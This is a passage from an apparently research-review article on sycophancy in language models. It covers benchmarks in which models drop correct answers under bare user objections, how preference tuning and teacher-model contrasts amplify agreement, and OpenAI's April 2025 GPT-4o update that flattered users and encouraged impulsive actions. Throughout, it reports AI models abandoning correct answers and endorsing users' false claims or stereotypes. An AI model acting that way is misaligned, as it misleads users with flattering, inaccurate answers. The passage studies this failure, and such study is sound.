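A more recent study, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attributes the cause almost entirely to post-training. It tested base and post-trained models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier reply in which the assistant had already chosen a wrong option.

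They kept questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, and counted a flip when the model switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested. The table's usable pairs are those in which the model either flipped or kept its correct answer. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Family | Base flips | Base usable pairs | Base rate | Post-trained flips | Post-trained usable pairs | Post-trained rate |
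|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 3,173 | 0.3% | 5,953 | 12,686 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 3,987 | 1.6% | 5,222 | 16,458 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 1,437 | 6.6% | 5,626 | 11,290 | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 3,707 | 7.6% | 7,146 | 11,046 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 10,248 | 54% | 3,677 | 15,583 | 24% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning, their term for post-training, largely creates the susceptibility. They treat Qwen as an exception and note that its developers used post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

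Yao and colleagues consider their results compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, but the flip rates conflict. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models flipped less often than their base models when the user made a plain claim. In Gupta and colleagues' study, which used the suggested-answer cue, the Llama-3.1-8B base model flipped in 2 of 412 pairs, while its post-trained version had a flip rate of 34%. De Marez and colleagues tested different questions and more models and, like Yao and colleagues, found fewer flips after post-training on average.

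The four base models that rarely flipped may have done so because they struggled to answer in the required format. They had only 13–34% as many usable pairs as their post-trained versions, while the Qwen base model, which flipped often, had 66%. For example, a model that nearly always chose the same letter would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions, and no cue would change its answer. The published counts don't show that this happened.

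Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of the cues inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to separate prompts on which the post-trained model flipped from those on which it held its answer. They then ran the same test on the base model's activity and subtracted the score for prompts without the cue, to control for question difficulty. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the base models, most cues added almost nothing to the score, but the user's suggested answer added 0.17. Base models' internal activity thus seems to reflect an explicit suggestion, which is consistent with the effect Yao and colleagues measured in these models.

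Gupta and colleagues measured OLMo-2's flip rate at several stages of post-training. It rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised instruction tuning, the largest jump between any two stages. Yao and colleagues found that OLMo-2's margins also grew during that stage. If both results hold for the same prompts, lower confidence does not explain the increase in flips. Either the cues had a much stronger effect after tuning, or the tuned model was the first in the series to answer these questions properly.

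## When models learn to give up answers in conversation

Post-trained models often drop a correct answer when a user objects to it, even if the objection contains no argument. In multiple-choice tests, most base models keep their answers after the same objection, so the behavior seems to come largely from post-training. Base models have also given up answers in other experiments, but those experiments used different prompts, questions and definitions of giving in.

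### What an objection should change

When a user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or another answer, the objection is evidence only to the extent that users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection then halves the odds that the answer is right. If the model gave its answer a 99% probability, that drops to 98%, and the model should keep the answer. If it gave its answer 55% and three rivals 15% each, the answer drops to 38% and each rival rises to 21%. The model should then express more doubt, but its first answer is still the most likely. Switching makes sense only if a rival was already more than half as likely as the first answer, which means a gap of less than 0.7 logits between them.

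A user who names an alternative gives more information, because the claim favours that answer over the other alternatives. Even then, a model should keep a firmly held answer more often than a loosely held one. These calculations assume that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. An overconfident model should treat its answer as less certain than its margin suggests.

Laban and colleagues tested how models respond to such objections in the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?* (2023). Accuracy fell after the challenge in all ten models. Every model changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, so the changes partly reflected uncertainty. Accuracy could still fall because the models also changed some correct answers, and changing a wrong answer does not always correct it. The most effective wording of the challenge reduced accuracy almost three times as much as the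 least effective, and the loss on one legal task was nearly eight times that on a task about logical fallacies. A capitulation rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, wording and task.

### A bare objection at each training stage

Yao and colleagues sent the objection to the same 7- and 8-billion-parameter models after each had answered a multiple-choice question. They ran all the models, even the base models, in a chat format. They counted how often the models changed a correct first answer, and again grouped the questions into fifths by margin. OLMo-2's base model is missing from the results because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

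On MMLU, the other three base models mostly kept their answers. They abandoned almost none of the answers in their most certain fifth and at most 20% in each other fifth, though Qwen2.5 exceeded that in its two least certain fifths. The released models abandoned over half of their least certain answers, and Llama-3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. Even in their most certain fifth, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their answers.

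Every post-trained checkpoint with a measurable base model gave up more answers than that base model at equal margins, so the difference must come from how the models respond to the objection. Post-training had also increased the models' margins, which should have made them give up fewer answers. The base models were less steady on a dataset with only two options per question, perhaps because doubting one of two answers amounts to proposing the other.

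Some models already capitulated after supervised instruction tuning, and preference tuning with DPO reduced capitulation in some models and increased it in others. In Tülu 3, the supervised checkpoint gave in most at every level of certainty, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, capitulation grew from the supervised checkpoint to DPO and again in the released model. In the Olmo 3 experiments mentioned earlier, capitulation also rose at the DPO stage.

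### When the user names an alternative

Yao and colleagues also had the user say "I think the answer is X", with X as a wrong option, after the model had answered. Post-trained models then adopted the wrong option on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question in the single-turn test. A user who still disagrees after seeing the model's answer may know slightly more than one who guesses in advance, but hardly enough to justify such a large difference.

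A large margin did little to stop most of these models from giving up an answer. On the fifth of questions where they were most certain, the post-trained OLMo-2 checkpoints gave up every answer, and Llama-3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct gave up nearly every one. Tülu 3 gave up between a third and three quarters, depending on the training stage. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception. It gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones, which it gave up less often than its base model did.

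Yao and colleagues call it compliance when a model gives up firmly held answers as readily as loosely held ones, because evidence should have less effect on a firmly held answer. This interpretation is less secure for models that gave up almost all their answers, since a very large push, equal on every question, would also overturn every answer. The Llama-3.1 base model is a clearer case because it gave up about half its answers at every level of certainty, which a push of constant size could not produce. Its behaviour also means that post-training is not the only source of compliance. The Mistral base model, by contrast, gave up none of its most certain answers.

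Tülu 3 and Llama-3.1 Instruct start from the same base model, but Tülu 3 kept many more of its most certain answers, so the details of post-training matter. The study can't show which details made the difference.

These results are based on a single answer letter, which the models gave without reasoning first. In a longer reply, a model could reach a different answer, or express doubt without changing its answer.

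### Base and tuned models in a debate

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested free-form replies over five turns. In one scenario of their benchmark, SYCON-Bench, they assigned the model a position in a debate, and the user repeated the same disagreement four times without giving a reason. In the other two, the user asked a question that assumed a stereotype or a false claim, then defended the assumption with anecdotes and other persuasive strategies. GPT-4o judged whether each reply held the expected position.

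Base models need help to take part in a conversation, so Hong and colleagues gave them four example dialogues in the prompt, two in which the assistant gave in and two in which it did not. In the debate, the base models still tended to repeat the same reply from the second turn onwards. They therefore compared models only on the second reply, counting how often a model that had defended its assigned position in the first reply still defended it. For stereotypes, they counted the turns before a model first failed to challenge the assumption.

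| Model pair | Debate position kept, base | Debate position kept, tuned | Turns held on stereotypes, base | Turns held on stereotypes, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 15% | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| Llama 8B | 94% | 45% | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 86% | 1.17 | 2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 98% | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| Llama 70B | 100% | 99% | 1.99 | 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 100% | 1.77 | 1.32 |

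Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning amplifies sycophancy. In the debate, the results for the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models fit that conclusion well, but tuning made almost no difference at 14B and 70B, and at 72B the tuned model was steadier. Some of the base models' consistency may come from repeating themselves. On stereotypes, five of the six tuned models failed sooner than their base models, while the tuned Gemma lasted twice as long as its base model. On false facts, the tuned model did better in four pairs and worse in the two Llama pairs, and the researchers saw no clear trend.

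Larger tuned models held their positions much longer in the debate. Qwen2.5 Instruct lasted an average of 0.8 turns at 7B, 3.7 at 14B and 4.9 at 72B. Part of this increase may reflect better instruction following, because the researchers had told the models which side to defend. On false facts, where the models had no assigned side, the average rose only from 1.9 turns at 7B to 2.4 at 72B.

The scores for stereotypes and false facts also count failures on the model's first reply, which are not capitulation because the user has not yet objected. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average of 0.72 turns on stereotypes means that it failed this way in at least 28% of those conversations. *FIGS* (2026) points out that users in SYCON-Bench never give a valid reason to change position. A model that ignored every argument would therefore score as well as one that rejected only bad arguments.

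### Pressure over 25 turns

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 25 turns and replaced the fixed follow-up messages with a language model playing a stubborn, mistaken user, such as one who believed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. After each reply, the simulated user chose a fallacy or plain pushback from a list of tactics and wrote a new argument. The conversation ended when the tested model asserted the false claim in its own voice, as generally true and without conditions. Hedged agreement did not count, so this definition of giving in is stricter than SYCON-Bench's.

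Tang and colleagues' collapse rates include models that never stated the correct fact. The table uses the paper's counts to remove these cases from the results for false facts.

| Model | No correct fact in first reply | Gave up a correct fact by turn 5 | Gave up a correct fact by turn 25 | Endorsed a stereotype by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 23% | 64% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 40% | 73% | 21% |
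| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 46% | 91% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 48% | 97% | 62% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 32% | 84% | 44% |

Olmo 3 7B Instruct has the highest rate of these models at turn 5 (57%) when initial errors are included. When they are excluded, it gave up fewer facts by that turn than three of the four commercial models, although the facts it got right at first were probably easier. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which could bias its own result. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

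These rates can only rise over the conversation, so a higher rate at turn 25 does not mean that models become easier to sway. If GPT-5.6 Terra had kept giving up answers at its average rate over the first four objections, it would have given up 80% of its correct answers by turn 25, but it gave up only 64%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did become easier to sway. At its initial rate, it would have given up 77% by turn 10, but it gave up 93%.

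The type of pressure also made a large difference. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a collapse rate of 50% with the adaptive user and 20% with SYCON-Bench's fixed messages. Across models, replies became weaker after 44% of emotional appeals and 22% of plain pushback. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so timing may explain some of that gap.

Tang and colleagues also tested the Olmo 3 base model with example dialogues, but excluded it from their further analysis. It often repeated one reply, and if that reply contained the correct position, the judge counted every repetition as the model keeping its position. The base model endorsed only 8% of the stereotypes, compared with 44% for the Instruct model, but this is poor evidence that it resisted the user.

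### Do base models already give in?

Yao and colleagues cite an apparent counterexample to their result. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) challenged models' free-form answers to TruthfulQA with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B lost 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B lost 51.7%. Yao and colleagues describe these as base models, but they may have been post-trained. The tables in the 2026 paper use "base" to mean a model without the researchers' intervention, and published replies such as "You're right to question me!" read like those of a post-trained assistant. If the models were post-trained, the results agree with those of Yao and colleagues.

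In the same experiment, reconsidering made Gemma less accurate overall. It changed from wrong to right on 11% of all questions and from right to wrong on 21%. Genadi and colleagues then altered the activity of selected attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Shifting this activity away from a pattern associated with capitulation cut Llama's rate of lost answers from 51.7% to 25.0%, and Gemma's from 40.7% to 34.4%. Shifting Gemma's activity towards a pattern associated with truthfulness made its answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave in.

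*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides stronger evidence that base models give in. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages on short moral accounts. They wrote the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user state the opposite opinion, make a bare challenge or send a neutral message. They measured capitulation as how much more often models changed the verdict after an opposing opinion or challenge than after the neutral message. This comparison matters because models often abandon a supplied verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining phase, Olmo 3 7B changed the verdict after 46% of neutral messages.

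In most lineages, models already gave in to opposing opinions before post-training. For Olmo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the phase that introduces instruction data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave in at its first measured checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, by contrast, the effect stayed low until supervised tuning, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, the effect changed by a median of 11 points from base to released model, rising in some and falling in others.

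Several differences in method could explain why Yao and colleagues found steadier base models. They challenged models on answers the models had generated, while Huang and Cai supplied verdicts that often contradicted what a model would have said. Huang and Cai also allowed only two possible verdicts, so even a bare challenge implied the other one. They used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of the chat format, because early Olmo 3 checkpoints failed a basic comprehension test in that format. Some of their base models, such as Olmo 3's, had already trained on instruction data.

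### Which answers a model gives up

Two models can give in equally often but on different questions. In an example from Huang and Cai, a narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to them. When an opposing opinion was added, the probability that Hermes 3 would drop the supplied verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's Llama-3.1 Instruct, which is built on the same base model, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

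They tested whether earlier checkpoints could help predict which verdicts a released model would give up under pressure, beyond what its behaviour without pressure predicted. Base models barely improved the predictions, even when they gave in often. In lineages with supervised tuning, the supervised checkpoint predicted part of the pattern and the DPO checkpoint usually predicted most of it. For Tülu 3 8B, the DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a model with different post-training on the same base removed 19%. DPO comes near the end of training, so its checkpoint should resemble the released model regardless of what DPO itself contributes.

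This pattern can help testers find, before release, the questions on which a model is most sensitive to pressure. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai found that 90% of the questions in the DPO checkpoint's most sensitive 20% were also in the released model's most sensitive 20%. The overlap was only 50% when they used a differently tuned model on the same base instead of the DPO checkpoint, and chance would give 20%.

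## How preference tuning produces agreement

Preference tuning can teach a model to agree with users even if nobody intends this. If the people who compare responses choose agreeable ones slightly too often, training can turn that small bias into a large change in behaviour. A model can also become more agreeable by training on responses written by agreeable models, even when the responses themselves don't show this tendency. However, some preference tuning methods leave a model's tendency to give in to users unchanged or reduce it.

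### What human judgements reward

The suspicion that human feedback rewards agreement is older, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested it on the preference data itself. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two responses for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

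P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which response was preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also raised that chance, so the data favoured agreement only when other things were equal.

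Sharma and colleagues also optimized responses against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2, which increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. In one test they used best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The responses selected this way were less truthful than those selected when the same reward model was first given a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could evidently identify some truthful answers that it ordinarily scored too low.

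Agreement is often correct, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. It compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote on responses from two models, and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. A language model graded how agreeable each response was. The gap in the last two columns is how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

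| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Part of this preference was justified, because it also appeared when the user's claim was valid. But when users made invalid claims about morality and relationships, Chatbot Arena voters clearly preferred responses that agreed, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred responses that corrected the user.

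One possible reason is that raters share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as happens in Chatbot Arena. The large gap in that dataset fits the conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

### How a small preference grows

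A preference for agreement first affects the reward r that RLHF fits to comparisons between responses. The fit usually assumes that response a beats response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), so the difference in reward is the log-odds that a wins. If an answer that agrees with a user's mistake beats a correction 55% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20.

Training then raises the expected reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal solution reweights the responses that the starting model would have given:

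new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(βr(y)) / Z

β is the strength of optimization, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney, and the starting model agrees in 20% of its responses. For simplicity, all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections get another. The table shows how often the model agrees after training.

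| Strength β | Agreeing answers win 55% of comparisons | Agreeing answers win 45% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45, or about 1.2. At β = 10, it multiplies them by (55/45)^10, or about 7.4. A slight bias among raters can therefore produce a model that agrees with the mistake most of the time.

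Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user. Let M_agree be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses, and M_correct the average over the corrections. Then:

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

Agreement with a false claim rises exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. If optimization is weak, this condition holds when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections.

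Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes the rate of agreement little if the starting model almost never agrees. In the example, if the model had agreed in only 0.1% of its responses, the same 55% preference at β = 10 would have raised agreement to 0.7%. A firmly held answer therefore gives some protection during training as well as in conversation.

### When agreement falls

If raters prefer corrections, the same process reduces agreement, as the last column of the table shows. Whether agreement rises or falls can also depend on how strongly the model is optimized, because at high β the few responses with the highest rewards dominate the average.

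Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, nine in ten corrections get 0, and the tenth, which is unusually clear, gets 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak optimization (β = 0.5) raises agreement from 20% to 23%. Stronger optimization (β = 2) lowers it to 4%, because the model gives the unusually clear correction most of the time. If a few agreeing answers are exceptionally appealing instead, weak optimization can reduce agreement and strong optimization can increase it.

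Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the other tenth lose 99% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons. Their average reward is still 0.09 below that of corrections, because fitting the near-certain losses requires giving those answers a much lower reward.

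Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user guessed at the answer or asked "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N increased, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and, as the theory predicts, less common on the rest.

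The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Different system prompts produced the two kinds of response, so the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself. In some of the listed prompts, the user also suggests the correct answer, so a higher reward for agreeing would be justified.

### A correction to the reward

The same mathematics gives a way to stop agreement from rising. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim:

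λ = (1/β) × ln(M_agree / M_correct), or 0 if that is negative

In the Sydney example, λ is 0.20, which equals the advantage that the raters' bias gave to agreeing answers. With this correction, agreement stays at 20% however strong the optimization is. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected model is the closest to the one ordinary training produces, so the correction removes as little as possible of what the model otherwise learns from the reward.

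The penalty doesn't remove the agreement the model began with. It also requires a reliable way to detect false claims and responses that endorse them, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors during optimization. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who had earlier reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

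### Agreement learned from neutral data

Capitulation can rise even when the comparisons don't visibly favour agreement, as the Olmo 3 experiments by Blank and colleagues show. They asked each checkpoint 1,000 MMLU questions, then objected to its correct answers in 11 ways that named no alternative, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." The 7-billion-parameter model gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised tuning, 32% after DPO, and 33% after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

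The developers created nearly half of the DPO pairs by "delta learning", which doesn't require judging individual responses. Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, on the theory that a model can learn from the difference in quality. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. When Blank and colleagues trained on each set separately, the capitulation rate was 38% with the delta-learning pairs and 21% with the GPT-judged pairs.

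They suspected that the student was learning from a difference in how readily the two teachers gave way. DPO rewards a response for being more probable under the model that wrote the preferred responses than under the one that wrote the rejected responses. If s_C and s_R are the capitulation rates of these two teachers, the reward for giving way should be roughly:

ln(s_C / s_R)

Qwen3-32B capitulated 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so this log-ratio is 3.1. To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more student models on new responses to the same prompts, pairing teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' capitulation rates. The table shows some of the pairs, with log-ratios calculated from the published rates. All the students started with a capitulation rate of 12.5%.

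| Preferred teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
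| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

How often a student gives way depends more on the contrast between its two teachers than on the preferred teacher's own rate. When Qwen3-14B was the preferred teacher, it gave way on only 5% of questions, but its student gave way on 37%, far more than either teacher. When OLMo-2-7B was preferred, it gave way on 46%, but its student gave way on only 18%, because the rejected teacher also gave way often.

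Reversing the labels in the original delta-learning data, so that DPO trained the student to prefer the small model's responses, cut the student's rate to 0.6%. With the original labels, the rate was 35% according to the paper's text and 38.1% according to its results table. But reversal isn't a practical remedy, because the student's MMLU accuracy fell to 39%, compared with 58% under the original labels. This was partly because many of its answers became so wordy that they reached the length limit before naming an option.

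After supervised tuning on the preferred responses alone, the model gave up 21% of its answers, and the increase was less than half of that from DPO. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected responses produced rates of 32–45%, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

Larger teachers tended to give way to objections more often than smaller ones, even though larger tuned models generally resist a wrong claim better when it comes with the question. In the Llama family, the rate of giving way rose with each increase in size. In Qwen3 it rose overall, from 0.6% for the smallest model to 13.6% for the largest, but the 14-billion-parameter model gave way slightly less often than the 4-billion one (5.3% against 6.7%). In OLMo 2, the 32-billion-parameter model gave way less often than the 7-billion one. A developer who trains a model to prefer a large teacher's answers over a small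 teacher's will therefore often, but not always, reward giving way by accident.

### Why filtering the data failed

Blank and colleagues found nothing in the data that would make a developer suspicious. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. Users corrected the assistant on a fact in just 11 pairs, and the assistant never wrongly gave in.

They also had a language model look for agreement of any kind. When exactly one of two responses endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. Based on its visible content, this dataset should have trained the model to correct users.

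This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which holds for whatever reward the model ends up optimizing. It shows that the reward for giving way can differ from what we would expect from how the training data treats agreement. Auditing the data for flattery or false agreement can therefore miss the problem.

More sophisticated filters failed too. One method compares the change in a model's internal activity during DPO with the difference between the two responses in each pair, then removes the pairs that match best. Its developers had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63% by removing 30,000 pairs, but removing up to 60,000 had little effect on capitulation. Blank and colleagues also tried the opposite, training models on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that another method had identified as most likely to encourage capitulation. These models capitulated at most 3 points more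 often than models trained on 25,000 random pairs.

The amount of data mattered more than the choice of pairs. Random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 75,000 delta-learning pairs produced rates of 14%, 27% and 31%. The model trained on 75,000 pairs matched the official DPO checkpoint's rate with less than a third as many pairs, so each pair seems to contribute a small part of the signal.

The experiments cover only one kind of capitulation. When the user's objection named a wrong option, the supervised checkpoint already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO left that rate almost unchanged at 96.7%. The students had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions were easy enough for all 49 checkpoints in the study to answer correctly. The rates may differ for larger models and harder questions.

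### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

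The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This can happen even if no individual signal changes. Suppose agreeing with a mistake scores 0.3 lower than correcting it on the primary signal, but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, agreeing scores 0.14 lower overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, and further optimization makes the model more agreeable. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.

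OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor safeguard because they reflected the same kind of short-term approval that the new reward had encouraged. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

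The OpenAI case is consistent with the theory but doesn't isolate the cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also noted that stored information about a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. Some of the agreement that users see in a product may therefore not come from preference tuning.

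### Consistency depends on the recipe

Preference tuning can make a model give way more or less often, depending on the responses used. In the official Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the capitulation rate fell from 11.4% after supervised tuning to 7.0% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with the same starting model and prompts, but used responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. Accuracy on MMLU was about the same in both cases, at 57.5% and 58.5%, so the choice of responses had little effect on what the model knew.

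The Olmo 3 experiments are also good evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between consistency and accuracy. With OLMo-2-32B as the preferred teacher and OLMo-2-7B as the rejected one, the student gave up 11.9% of its answers and scored 57.6% on MMLU. With the original Qwen3 teachers, it scored almost the same but gave up its answers more than three times as often. The experiments are weaker evidence about the other aims of preference tuning, such as clear writing and useful advice, which MMLU does not measure.

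Blank and colleagues recommend choosing preferred and rejected responses from models that capitulate about equally often, for example by having a judge select from a large pool. This may only reduce the problem, since training on the GPT-judged half of the Olmo 3 data still raised capitulation from 12.5% to 21.1%. Measuring the teacher models' capitulation rates before training would be a more direct precaution.

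Such a fix may not carry over to other kinds of pressure. When the objection named a wrong option, the student of the two OLMo 2 teachers still gave way 96.8% of the time. After training on the Qwen3 responses, Tülu 3 gave way more often to objections without an alternative, but its rate of accepting a wrong option named by the user fell from 71.4% to 59.7%. A developer who tests only one wording could mistake a shift between these failures for an improvement.

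When a language model replaces human raters, its instructions also affect how much the trained model agrees with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, using judges told to emphasise or suppress a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. They chose 20 values likely to favour sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasised versions and 36.9% with the suppressed ones, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. The emphasised version produced more agreement for all 20 values, but for 20 values chosen at random the effect went in both directions. Asking a judge to reward kindness can therefore increase agreement if the instructions define kindness as not contradicting the user.

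Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose collecting human preference data from more representative annotators and better balancing cases where agreement is right with cases where it is wrong, but they did not train models on such data. Rebalancing should help where raters visibly favour agreement with false claims, as in parts of Chatbot Arena. It would probably not have prevented the rise in agreement in Olmo 3, whose training pairs already favoured correcting false claims.

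## Extended reasoning and the stability of final answers

Models that reason before answering are usually less affected by how a question is worded, largely because they get more questions right. On hard questions, their answers can still differ from one run to the next, and they differ most where the reasoning is longest. Longer reasoning probably doesn't cause this inconsistency, because giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more consistent in most cases. It is much less clear whether reasoning also helps a model keep a correct answer when a user objects.

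### How a trace can steady or unsettle an answer

Suppose a user words the same arithmetic problem in two ways. A model that reasons can turn both versions into the same equation, and the original wording then matters little. It can also check its result and correct a mistake before it answers.

A reasoning trace gives two runs of a model more chances to diverge. Models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so a model may make an assumption in one run that it doesn't make in another. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that changes the answer, a 10-step trace avoids all such errors about 90% of the time, and a 100-step trace only 37%. If the model later corrects nine in ten of these errors, a 100-step trace ends with none uncorrected about 90% of the time. The effect of longer reasoning therefore depends on how well the model corrects itself.

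Three kinds of comparison are easy to confuse here:

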